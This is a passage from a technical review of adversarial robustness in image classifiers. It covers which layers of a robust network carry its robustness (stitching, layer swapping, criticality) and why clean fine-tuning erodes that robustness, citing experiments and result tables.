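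When Balogh and Jelasity trained this joining layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, every pairing of robust and ordinary networks kept its clean accuracy, wherever they made the join. Robust accuracy was much harder to keep, even when they trained the joining layer adversarially. They measured it with AutoAttack:

| First part | Last part | Where the join preserves robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | at any depth |
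| Robust | Ordinary | only near the output |
| Ordinary | Robust | partly, and only very near the input |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | nowhere |

A network with an ordinary first part and a robust last part soon loses its robustness as the join moves toward the output, which supports the claim that robust early layers are necessary. They are not sufficient in general, because a network with a robust first part and an ordinary last part is robust only when the join is near the output. This is consistent with the retraining experiments, where the early modules could adapt to the late ones. Here both parts were frozen, and only the thin layer between them could adapt.

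Balogh and Jelasity conclude that robust and ordinary networks differ most in their middle layers, after basic image processing but before they group images by class. By the last few layers, both kinds of network have formed these groups, so those layers are easy to exchange between them. Even the last layers of a network trained on SVHN's house numbers could replace those of a CIFAR-10 network with little loss of clean accuracy.

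A failed join is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the joining layer may have trained badly. With purely adversarial training, some joined networks put most images into a single class, so their robust accuracy of about 10% isn't evidence about how robust the layers are.

Successful joins can also mislead. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. In the deep layers, it joined well to a network trained on normal CIFAR-10 images, although the two relied on quite different information. For a stricter test, they trained the joining layer on artificial images, made by adjusting random noise until the first network represented it almost exactly as it represents real photographs. If the second network represents these images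 differently from the photographs, the join fails.

Under this test, robust and ordinary networks were less alike than earlier stitching had suggested, and pairs of robust networks were the most alike. So ordinary last layers may work differently from the robust ones they can replace. Their success as replacements shows that the robust layers below pass on enough stable information for ordinary last layers to use, which is what matters for someone who wants to retrain only the last layers.

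### Robust deep features depend on early layers

Shafahi and colleagues' conclusion about deep features fits these results once we remember that every deep feature is computed from the outputs of earlier layers. Suppose layer i can magnify a change in its input by at most a factor of $K_i$. For a backbone with L layers, the change in the representation then satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\ \le\ K_1K_2\cdots K_L\,\|\delta\|$$

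If the three stages of a backbone can stretch a perturbation by factors of at most 1, 2 and 1, the whole backbone can at most double its length. Replacing the first stage with an ordinary one whose factor is 10 raises that limit from 2 to 20, even though the later stages keep the same weights. The robustness of the original deep features therefore depended on the robust first stage.

Retraining only the head leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, so most of the robustness can survive. Retraining the first two modules on clean data disrupts the robust features that every later layer depends on.

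The product doesn't explain why early layers seem to matter more on CIFAR-10, since replacing the last stage with one whose factor is 10 would also raise the limit to 20. The likely reason is that robust early layers have already weakened many of the patterns an attacker can easily change, so a late stage trained on their output with clean data has fewer fragile patterns to learn from. An early stage trained on clean data receives input much closer to the pixels, where all of those patterns are still present.

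The layers where an attack does visible damage may not be the ones that carry the robustness. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) examined an ordinary Wide ResNet under attack at 8/255. It used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map, and counted an attacked image as overlapping with its original if the two were closer together than the original was to any clean image of another class. Nearly all images overlapped in the first layers, but almost none did after the first block of the last group.

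A small difference in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones, so the last group may not be the part that needs repair. Adversarially retraining only late modules did not make Siddiqui and Breuel's networks robust. The map may also distort distances. In the second network that Valentim and colleagues studied, overlap fell sharply at one early layer and then recovered almost completely, which could be a real effect or an artifact of the map.

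*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that neutralising an attack's effects in a transformer's first layer is enough to restore high accuracy, whereas neutralising them in only the last few layers leaves accuracy near zero. This is close to inevitable, because if the first layer's output returns to what it would have been for the clean image, the later layers have no adversarial change to magnify. The result is good evidence about how damage spreads but weak evidence about where adversarial training puts robustness.

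In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) injected adversarial noise into a network's hidden layers during training and found that they needed to inject it only into the shallow ones.

### Swapping layers in a vision-language model

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for early layers. They compared ordinary CLIP with FARE and TeCoA, two versions adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet at 4/255. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, so it needs no new head for a new dataset.

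To compare layers, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). We first run the same n images through two layers. For each layer, we make an n × n table of how similar its representations of every pair of images are. CKA measures how well the two tables, K and L, agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\ \mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

Multiplying by H subtracts averages from the tables, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. If both layers place cats near dogs and far from lorries, CKA is high, even if the numbers in their representations differ. Rotating or rescaling all of a layer's representations doesn't change CKA.

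The first block of each robust model did not resemble any block of ordinary CLIP. The early blocks of ordinary CLIP were most similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust models, as if adversarial fine-tuning had moved the usual early processing a few blocks later. CKA can't show that this shift causes the robustness. Balogh and Jelasity cite work in which CKA gave high similarity scores to the early layers of networks that behaved very differently.

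Nie and colleagues replaced CLIP's layers with those of a robust model, either FARE or TeCoA, one at a time, starting from the input. Both robust models began as copies of CLIP, so their layers fit into it without a joining layer. On Caltech256 at 4/255, replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, with FARE's raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

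The paper also examines the two replaced parts. FARE's embedding layer responds more strongly than CLIP's to broad shapes and less strongly to fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies. Its first attention layer produces nearly the same output for every image. Its output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.) This layer may help robustness mainly because its output hardly depends on the image, which gives an attacker little to change.

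As Nie and colleagues replaced the middle and deep layers with robust ones, both clean and robust accuracy fell on datasets of flowers, dishes and cars, which were not used in the adversarial fine-tuning. They attribute this to overfitting to ImageNet.

There are good reasons to doubt the robust accuracies, however. The 80.7% is far above the roughly 66% that Hua and colleagues' best Swin models reached on the same dataset at the same budget, even though those models were adversarially trained on Caltech256 itself. Nie and colleagues say they used AutoAttack, but they seem to have used only its first component, because they give identical averages under both names. Ordinary PGD should be weaker than their attack, yet it reduced one of their defences to 39.2%, compared with 48.4% for their attack.

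Placing a fixed filter that removes fine detail in front of unmodified CLIP, which had no adversarial training, raised robust accuracy on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%. This is the most suspicious result, because an attacker can easily compute gradients through such a filter and should be able to find perturbations that pass through it. Scores like these would result if the perturbations were made for the original CLIP and not adapted to the altered model. Early layers would then look important partly because replacing them disrupts perturbations made for the old ones. An adaptive attack on each hybrid model would show whether this happened. Until someone runs one, the claim that two early components hold nearly all the robustness is weakly supported.

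### Which layers are safe to retrain

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing safety, with a measure they call module robust criticality. (Their "module" is a single layer.) Let R be the average loss on adversarial images and $\theta^{(i)}$ the weights of layer i. The layer's criticality is the largest rise in R that a limited change to its weights can cause:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta^{(i)}\|\le 0.1\,\|\theta^{(i)}\|} R(\theta+\Delta\theta^{(i)})-R(\theta)$$

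The factor of 0.1 is the limit they used in their experiments. They estimate the maximum as follows:

1. Make adversarial images with PGD-10 on the original network, and keep them fixed.
2. Freeze every layer except i.
3. Change that layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images, for ten passes.
4. Scale the change back whenever it exceeds 10% of the length of the layer's weights.
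5. Record the final rise in loss.

In a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of the network's four stages added 0.09 to the loss and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to a layer in the last stage added 12.94 to the loss and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all the network had.

The most critical layer is a late one, presumably because a damaging change close to the output can make the model misclassify every image, including clean ones. Criticality doesn't separate a loss of robustness from a general loss of accuracy, so a high value is poor evidence that robustness in particular resides in that layer.

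Zhu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a layer can't raise the adversarial loss by more than the layer's criticality, as long as its weights stay within the limit. This follows from the definition of criticality as the maximum increase over all weights within that limit. The bound isn't guaranteed in practice, because estimating criticality with ten passes on fixed adversarial images may miss the worst change, and fine-tuning doesn't enforce the limit.

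They then trained only the least critical layer on clean images for ten epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.001. Next, they tried various mixtures of the old and new weights and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those that lost no more than 0.1 points of robust accuracy. Across three networks and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.53 points. Robust accuracy barely moved, partly because the selection rule excluded mixtures with larger losses.

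A comparison of different layers in the CIFAR-10 network tells us more about safety:

| Trained on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Training only the least critical layer preserves robustness best, but its advantage is only about a point. Even training every layer lowered robust accuracy by just one point. The gap between layers may be even smaller, because the figures for the least critical layer were measured after mixing, while the losses in the other rows are larger than the mixing rule allows.

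Layers that are safe to fine-tune individually may not be safe to fine-tune together. Training the two least critical layers together lowered robust accuracy to 52.47%, about as much as training the most critical layer alone. Zhu and colleagues point out that they measured each layer's criticality with all the others fixed, so it can't predict what happens when several are trained together. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning a highly critical layer could improve both clean and robust accuracy.

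Early layers look less safe to change in an experiment by Balogh and Jelasity. They cut a robust network in two, rejoined it to itself with a joining layer, and trained only that layer on clean images. Much of the robustness disappeared when the join was in the first half of the network, even though the original weights were unchanged, but robustness largely survived when the join was near the output. The joining layer has only 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 weights in the first blocks of a standard ResNet-18, which have 64 channels. These results fit the near-total loss that Hua and colleagues saw when they tuned only a transformer's biases, and suggest that training a few weights in early layers can reduce robustness more than training many in late ones.

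### Moving to a new task

All the clean retraining in these experiments used the network's original dataset, which probably makes retraining look safer than it is in transfer. Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost one point of robust accuracy when they retrained all its layers. Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network lost nearly all its robustness when it was fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with the same starting learning rate but for twice as many epochs. The networks and schedules differ, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

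A new task also affects which layers must change. The robust CIFAR-10 networks already had late layers suited to their classes, so clean training had little to correct. A model that must learn to tell leaf diseases apart may need new features in the middle layers where robust and ordinary networks differ most. Balogh and Jelasity joined CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks but measured only clean accuracy, so their results don't show whether robustness would survive such a change.

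For the leaf classifier, it is sensible to start by freezing the early and middle layers and retraining from the output backwards, checking robust accuracy after each extra block. A backbone for full-sized photographs is closer to the ImageNet ResNet-50, whose middle modules also mattered, than to the CIFAR-10 models, whose results alone would suggest freezing much less.

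## Why clean fine-tuning of all weights erodes robustness

Clean fine-tuning lowers the loss on unmodified images, and that loss has no term for what happens under attack. The loss on attacked images is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\mathcal{L}+(\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L})$$

The loss under attack is the clean loss plus the rise that an attack causes. Adversarial training lowers this sum, whereas clean fine-tuning lowers only the clean loss. Clean fine-tuning would therefore make an update that cuts the clean loss by 0.02 but adds 0.5 to the rise under attack, while adversarial training would avoid it.

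This explains why robustness can disappear, but not why it usually does, since an update that lowers the clean loss could equally leave the second part unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues retrained every layer of a robust CIFAR-10 network on clean CIFAR-10 images, its robust accuracy fell by only a point. Full fine-tuning made Nern and colleagues' ImageNet backbone far more robust on Fashion-MNIST. So when robustness collapses, something else must be moving the weights towards fragile solutions.

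### Feature distortion from a new head

Kumar and colleagues blame the new head. They analysed a two-layer linear model in which the backbone is a matrix B, the head is a vector v and the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. With a squared loss, each update changes the backbone in proportion to

$$\sum_i r_i\,v\,x_i^\top,\qquad r_i=y_i-v^\top Bx_i$$

where $r_i$ is the error on training example i. The errors are largest at the start, while the head is still random, and the changes they cause are lopsided. Each one is built from training inputs, so the backbone's response to any direction perpendicular to all of them stays exactly as it was. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

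For example, suppose the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, the pretrained backbone computes $x_1+x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. Linear probing learns a head weight of 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Full fine-tuning from a head weight of 0 changes both layers and ends with a backbone that computes $1.6x_1+x_2$ and a head weight of 1.25. Together they compute $2x_1+1.25x_2$, which is correct on all the training data but wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero.

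Kumar and colleagues proved that, with good pretrained features and a random head, fine-tuning has this kind of error throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. The argument for LP-FT is that if the features are perfect and fine-tuning starts from the linear-probed head, all the errors $r_i$ are already zero and the weights don't change.

The evidence on distribution shift is good. Accuracy on shifted images, averaged across ten shifts, was 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for LP-FT. On one animal dataset, LP-FT moved the representations about 20 times less than full fine-tuning. But the distortion was weaker than in the linear model, where unfamiliar directions don't move at all. Full fine-tuning moved the representations of shifted images only 11% less than those of familiar ones.

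A model can also make more errors on unfamiliar images without being more sensitive to attack. In the example above, the distorted, fine-tuned model does worse under distribution shift but is slightly harder to attack. An attacker who can change each input by ε can shift its output by only 3.25ε, compared with 4ε for the linear-probed model.

LP-FT is therefore a useful test of whether the random head matters for adversarial robustness, and results on transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 show that the random head can't be the main cause of the loss there. Nern and colleagues' LP-FT model kept even less robust accuracy than plain full fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues also trained the head alone for the first 10,000 of 20,000 updates, and their almost unconstrained model still ended with 0.61% robust accuracy.

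The formula suggests why LP-FT didn't help on CIFAR-10. A trained head protects the backbone only if it leaves little error. Linear probing reached 96.5% on the animal dataset of Kumar and colleagues, but only 70.9% on CIFAR-10 with the robust CIFAR-100 backbone, so plenty of error remained to drive changes in the backbone. This is probably not the full explanation, since LP-FT also didn't help on Fashion-MNIST with the same backbone, where the linear head had reached 84%.

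### Forgetting, and a penalty on movement

Catastrophic forgetting means that a network loses an old skill as it learns a new one, and *BIRD* still used the term in 2025 for the loss of robustness in fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty to the clean loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2$$

The second term measures how far fine-tuning has moved an image's representation from the one the original robust backbone gave it. A large λ nearly freezes the representation, while a λ close to zero amounts to ordinary full fine-tuning. If movement of the representation destroys robustness, robust accuracy should fall as λ falls.

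Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own robust CIFAR-100 network. Both groups transferred their networks to CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a perturbation size of 8/255. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| λ | Shafahi and colleagues, PGD-20 | Chen and colleagues, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.39% / 18.62% | 74.87% / 17.59% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% / 17.55% | 81.45% / 16.67% |
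| 0.005 | 79.35% / 17.61% | 84.86% / 8.59% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% / 15.42% | not run |
| 0.001 | 86.15% / 4.70% | 89.87% / 0.22% |
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% / 0.61% | not run |

As clean accuracy rises, robust accuracy falls slowly at first and then sharply. In the runs of Shafahi and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by one point over the first six-point gain in clean accuracy. Lowering λ from 0.0025 to 0.001 then raised clean accuracy by four points and lowered robust accuracy by eleven. The two groups disagree about which λ is too small, but their results agree closely when we compare models of equal clean accuracy. In both, robustness holds until clean accuracy reaches about 82% and then collapses.

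Shafahi and colleagues kept the batch normalisation parameters fixed while they trained the backbone, so changes in those can't explain the collapse.

New classes are enough to erode robustness, even when the images are of the same kind. When Shafahi and colleagues moved a network from one half of CIFAR-100's classes to the other, robust accuracy was 15.68% at λ = 0.01, about the same as with a frozen backbone. It fell to 10.52% at λ = 0.005 and 1.92% at λ = 0.001.

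By contrast, retraining on the original task barely reduced robustness. With λ = 0.001, the robust CIFAR-100 network kept all its robustness on CIFAR-100. With a penalty 100 times weaker, it had 21.83% robust accuracy, against 22.76% before retraining, and the CIFAR-10 network had 45.31%, against 45.84%. Some settings appeared to raise robustness by a point or more under PGD, but most of that gain disappeared under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A weak penalty is enough here probably because the network already fits its training images, so retraining does little to change its weights.

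This is strong evidence that movement of the representation matters, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly and two groups got the same result. But a penalty that stops a backbone from losing old features also stops it from gaining new ones, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the harm comes from losing robust features or from adding fragile ones.

Clean fine-tuning may make a network fragile without destroying its useful features, though the evidence here comes from an adversarial training experiment that included no clean fine-tuning. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as adversarial training continues. It follows the images that a ResNet-18 could classify under attack at the peak but not at the end. The final network still classified those images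 well when they were clean, but its accuracy on them dropped steeply as the perturbation grew. The paper concludes that the useful features survived and that the network had probably added fragile noise on top of them.

The penalty also depends on the pretrained features suiting the new task. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1, the strongest setting in the table, to transfer a model from CIFAR-100 to German traffic signs, and the model reached 70.34% clean accuracy and 15.85% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning the last six blocks with no penalty gave about ten points more clean accuracy and almost twice the robust accuracy. *BIRD* argues more generally that preserving the representation works only if its robust features suit the new domain, which requires a large and varied pretraining dataset.

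### Layers that amplify a perturbation

Each layer of a backbone can stretch a perturbation by up to some factor. The product of these factors limits how much the whole backbone can stretch it, so small increases in many layers can raise that limit a lot. If fine-tuning raises the factor of each of ten layers from 1 to 1.25, the limit for all ten rises from 1 to about 9.3. For comparison, full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 backbone about ninefold.

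For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the largest possible stretch is the largest singular value of W, written σ(W). Chen and colleagues used this to limit amplification during clean fine-tuning. They replaced the weights of every retrained layer with

$$W_*=\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

which caps the layer's stretch at β. With β = 0.4, two such layers in a row can pass on at most 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of a perturbation's length. For the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, under PGD-100 at 8/255, the results were:

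| Blocks retrained | No constraint, clean / robust | Constraint, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.22% / 25.23% | 83.72% / 26.29% |
| 6 | 86.92% / 25.38% | 86.87% / 27.95% |
| 8 | 90.82% / 18.54% | 90.92% / 29.97% |

The constraint adds one point of robust accuracy when four blocks are retrained and eleven points when eight are. This is expected if the retrained layers cause the amplification, since retraining more layers can then reduce robustness more. Clean accuracy hardly changes.

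Robustness also depends on the strength of the constraint. In a related set of runs with eight retrained blocks, robust accuracy rose from 17.62% at β = 1 to 21.60% at β = 0.6 and 29.34% at β = 0.4, while clean accuracy stayed between 91.10% and 91.71%. The constrained networks also average the two inputs, instead of adding them, wherever a ResNet shortcut rejoins the main path. Averaging alone does not explain the gain, because the networks do it at every β and the model at β = 1 was no more robust than an unconstrained one.

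These runs started from a source network trained adversarially with an added penalty on differences between the early features of clean and perturbed images. The penalty helped when four or six blocks were retrained, but not when eight were. Robust early features apparently help little if many later layers can magnify the remaining differences.

The constraint may not work exactly as the formula implies. Batch normalisation layers can scale a shrunken output back up, because their statistics adapt in the retrained part of the network. For convolutions, Chen and colleagues computed σ from a flattened version of the filters, which only approximates the true stretch. They also kept the early layers frozen, so they didn't test whether the constraint can preserve robustness during full fine-tuning.

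A layer can also amplify perturbations more when its weights are concentrated in a few directions. A matrix with four singular values of 3 has the same overall size (the root of the sum of squares) as one with a single singular value of 6 and three zeros, but the second can stretch a perturbation twice as far. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) pushed networks towards such concentration, which makes them easier to compress, and robustness fell. In a comparison of two small networks, attacks on the concentrated one mainly used its few strongest directions, while attacks on the ordinary one used many.

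This weakness carries over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with increasing amounts of concentration, froze them and trained linear heads on CIFAR-10. The more concentrated backbones gave less robust classifiers. But the researchers created the concentration on purpose, so their results don't show that clean fine-tuning produces it.

### Fragile features that help clean accuracy

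Some patterns in an image predict its class well but change under tiny perturbations. Researchers call these non-robust features, and clean training does not penalize a network for using them.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) argue in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* that fine-tuned models are fragile because they inherit non-robust features from pretraining. They offer this as an alternative to the forgetting account of Shafahi and colleagues. Their main experiments compare ResNet-18s trained from scratch on a target dataset with ResNet-18s given standard ImageNet pretraining and then fully fine-tuned on clean images. They also fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained version. The attack is PGD-10 with a very small budget, apparently 0.5/255. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

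| Target | From scratch | Ordinary backbone, fine-tuned | Robust backbone, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% / 57.33% | 95.54% / 1.34% | 95.78% / 66.10% |
| Noisy letters | 100.00% / 99.92% | 99.94% / 2.90% | 99.94% / 99.31% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 60.62% / 40.23% | 89.78% / 15.70% | 86.02% / 75.44% |
| Flowers | 61.29% / 55.96% | 91.98% / 27.86% | 86.23% / 77.98% |
| Car models | 74.54% / 53.61% | 81.25% / 18.57% | 61.87% / 45.49% |

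A model fine-tuned from ordinary pretraining is much more fragile than one trained from scratch, even where pretraining adds nothing to clean accuracy. The clearest case is the easy task of telling a noisy A from a noisy O. Under attack, a network trained from scratch classifies the letters almost perfectly, while the fine-tuned network gets nearly every one wrong. The result depends somewhat on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned model did better on flowers, with 11.35% accuracy against 3.48% for the model trained from scratch.

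Zhang and colleagues traced the source of the fragility using universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that make a model assign almost any image to one chosen class. Each pattern therefore shows what the model uses as evidence for that class. Patterns that fooled the finished letter classifier already worked in the first batches of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters. Patterns made on the pretrained ImageNet network also fooled the models fine-tuned on the other datasets, but barely affected models trained from scratch. This is fairly good evidence that the fine-tuned models inherited their fragility from the pretrained network, though perturbations made on one network tend to work on any close copy of it.

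Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each target dataset lay from ImageNet in the pretrained network's representation. Models fine-tuned on more distant datasets generally lost a larger share of their correct answers under attack. The correlation is weak, with only seven datasets, and the datasets also differ in image size, number of classes and difficulty.

The disagreement with the forgetting account is smaller than it seems. An ordinary backbone has very little robustness to forget and many fragile features to pass on. A robust backbone has robustness to forget but few fragile features, so if such features make it less robust, fine-tuning must add them or strengthen weak ones. The experiments with universal perturbations can't show that this happens because they used only ordinary backbones.

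The last column of the table compares the robust backbone with an ordinary one, a comparison missing from Nern and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the robust backbone has 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary one has 1.34%. The perturbation budget and the network are both smaller than in the ImageNet experiments, but the gap shows that much of the robustness against very small perturbations can survive clean training of every weight.

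During fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues also penalised how far the representation moves relative to a change in the pixels. Starting from the robust backbone, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.10% to 88.63%, and it helped on all seven datasets. The result seems to further support amplification as a cause, although some of the added robustness is probably new rather than preserved from the backbone, because the penalty, like adversarial training, requires a search for the worst perturbation of each training image.

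### Learning rates

If fine-tuning erodes robustness by moving the weights away from their pretrained values, smaller steps should erode it less. Yamada and Otani's finding that lower learning rates reduce the percentage drop is consistent with this, but it concerns image corruptions, not adversarial attacks. They took an ImageNet network pretrained on corrupted images and fully fine-tuned it for object detection.

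The lower rates left the detector with worse scores on both clean and corrupted images. A detector that has barely learned its task has less performance to lose, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that its robustness was better preserved. Training each run to the same clean score would be a fairer test.

A low learning rate alone is not enough to preserve robustness to adversarial attacks. Nern and colleagues started full fine-tuning at 0.001, a hundredth of the rate that Chen and colleagues used, and still lost nearly all the robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained for twenty passes over the data, which is long enough for small updates to add up.

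### Fine-tuning after pruning

All these explanations start from a fine-tuning objective that leaves out attacks, but Barsbey and colleagues found a case where including adversarial images in fine-tuning didn't solve the problem. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruned whole filters from each layer, and fine-tuned the remaining network on the same dataset. As they pruned more of the network, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, whether they fine-tuned on clean or adversarial images.

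So the missing adversarial term can't be the only cause in pruned networks. Barsbey and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves some parts of the network much stronger than others, which would amplify perturbations as their theory describes.

Fine-tuning after pruning is only loosely parallel to transfer, since it has to repair the damage from pruning. In that respect, it may be more like moving to a new task than lightly retraining on the old one, because in both cases the remaining features don't fit the task and the weights have to change a lot. Adversarial fine-tuning works much better with intact backbones, as Hua and colleagues' results with the Swin transformer showed.

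### How the causes could combine

Movement of the representation and amplification have the best support, because researchers changed each one during clean fine-tuning of a robust backbone and measured the effect under attack. They also changed the starting head, with mixed results. The evidence on learning rates also comes from experiments that changed them, but it covers only robustness to corruptions. The evidence for fragile features consists of correlations and diagnostic attacks on ordinary backbones.

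These may well be parts of one process. New classes leave errors that the old features can't correct, so training on the clean loss keeps changing the backbone. Starting from a trained head reduces only the errors that a linear head can fix. Some of the patterns that would reduce the remaining errors are faint, and they affect the class scores only if the layers above magnify them. Those layers also magnify the same patterns when an attacker adds them to another image. Learning a fragile feature and raising a layer's stretch could therefore be the same change in the weights. Early layers would be especially risky to retrain because every layer above them can magnify the patterns they pass on.

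One result doesn't fit neatly. If clean accuracy depended on magnifying faint patterns, limiting the magnification should lower it. Yet Chen and colleagues had three models with about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their robust accuracies were far apart:

| How they trained the model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, weak penalty on movement | 89.87% | 0.22% |
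| Last eight blocks, no constraint | 90.82% | 18.54% |
| Last eight blocks, stretch limited | 90.92% | 29.97% |

The model with almost no robustness is also the least accurate of the three. Much of the robustness was therefore lost without any gain in accuracy, at least for this pair of datasets, and the loss looks more like a by-product of unconstrained training than a trade-off for a better classifier.

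Two experiments would help separate the causes. The first is to fine-tune the whole network, with no layers frozen, while limiting how much each layer can amplify changes in its input. If robustness survived, amplification would be the main way it is lost. The second is to fine-tune a robust backbone on target images with the fragile patterns removed. If robustness collapsed anyway, those patterns could not be the main cause.
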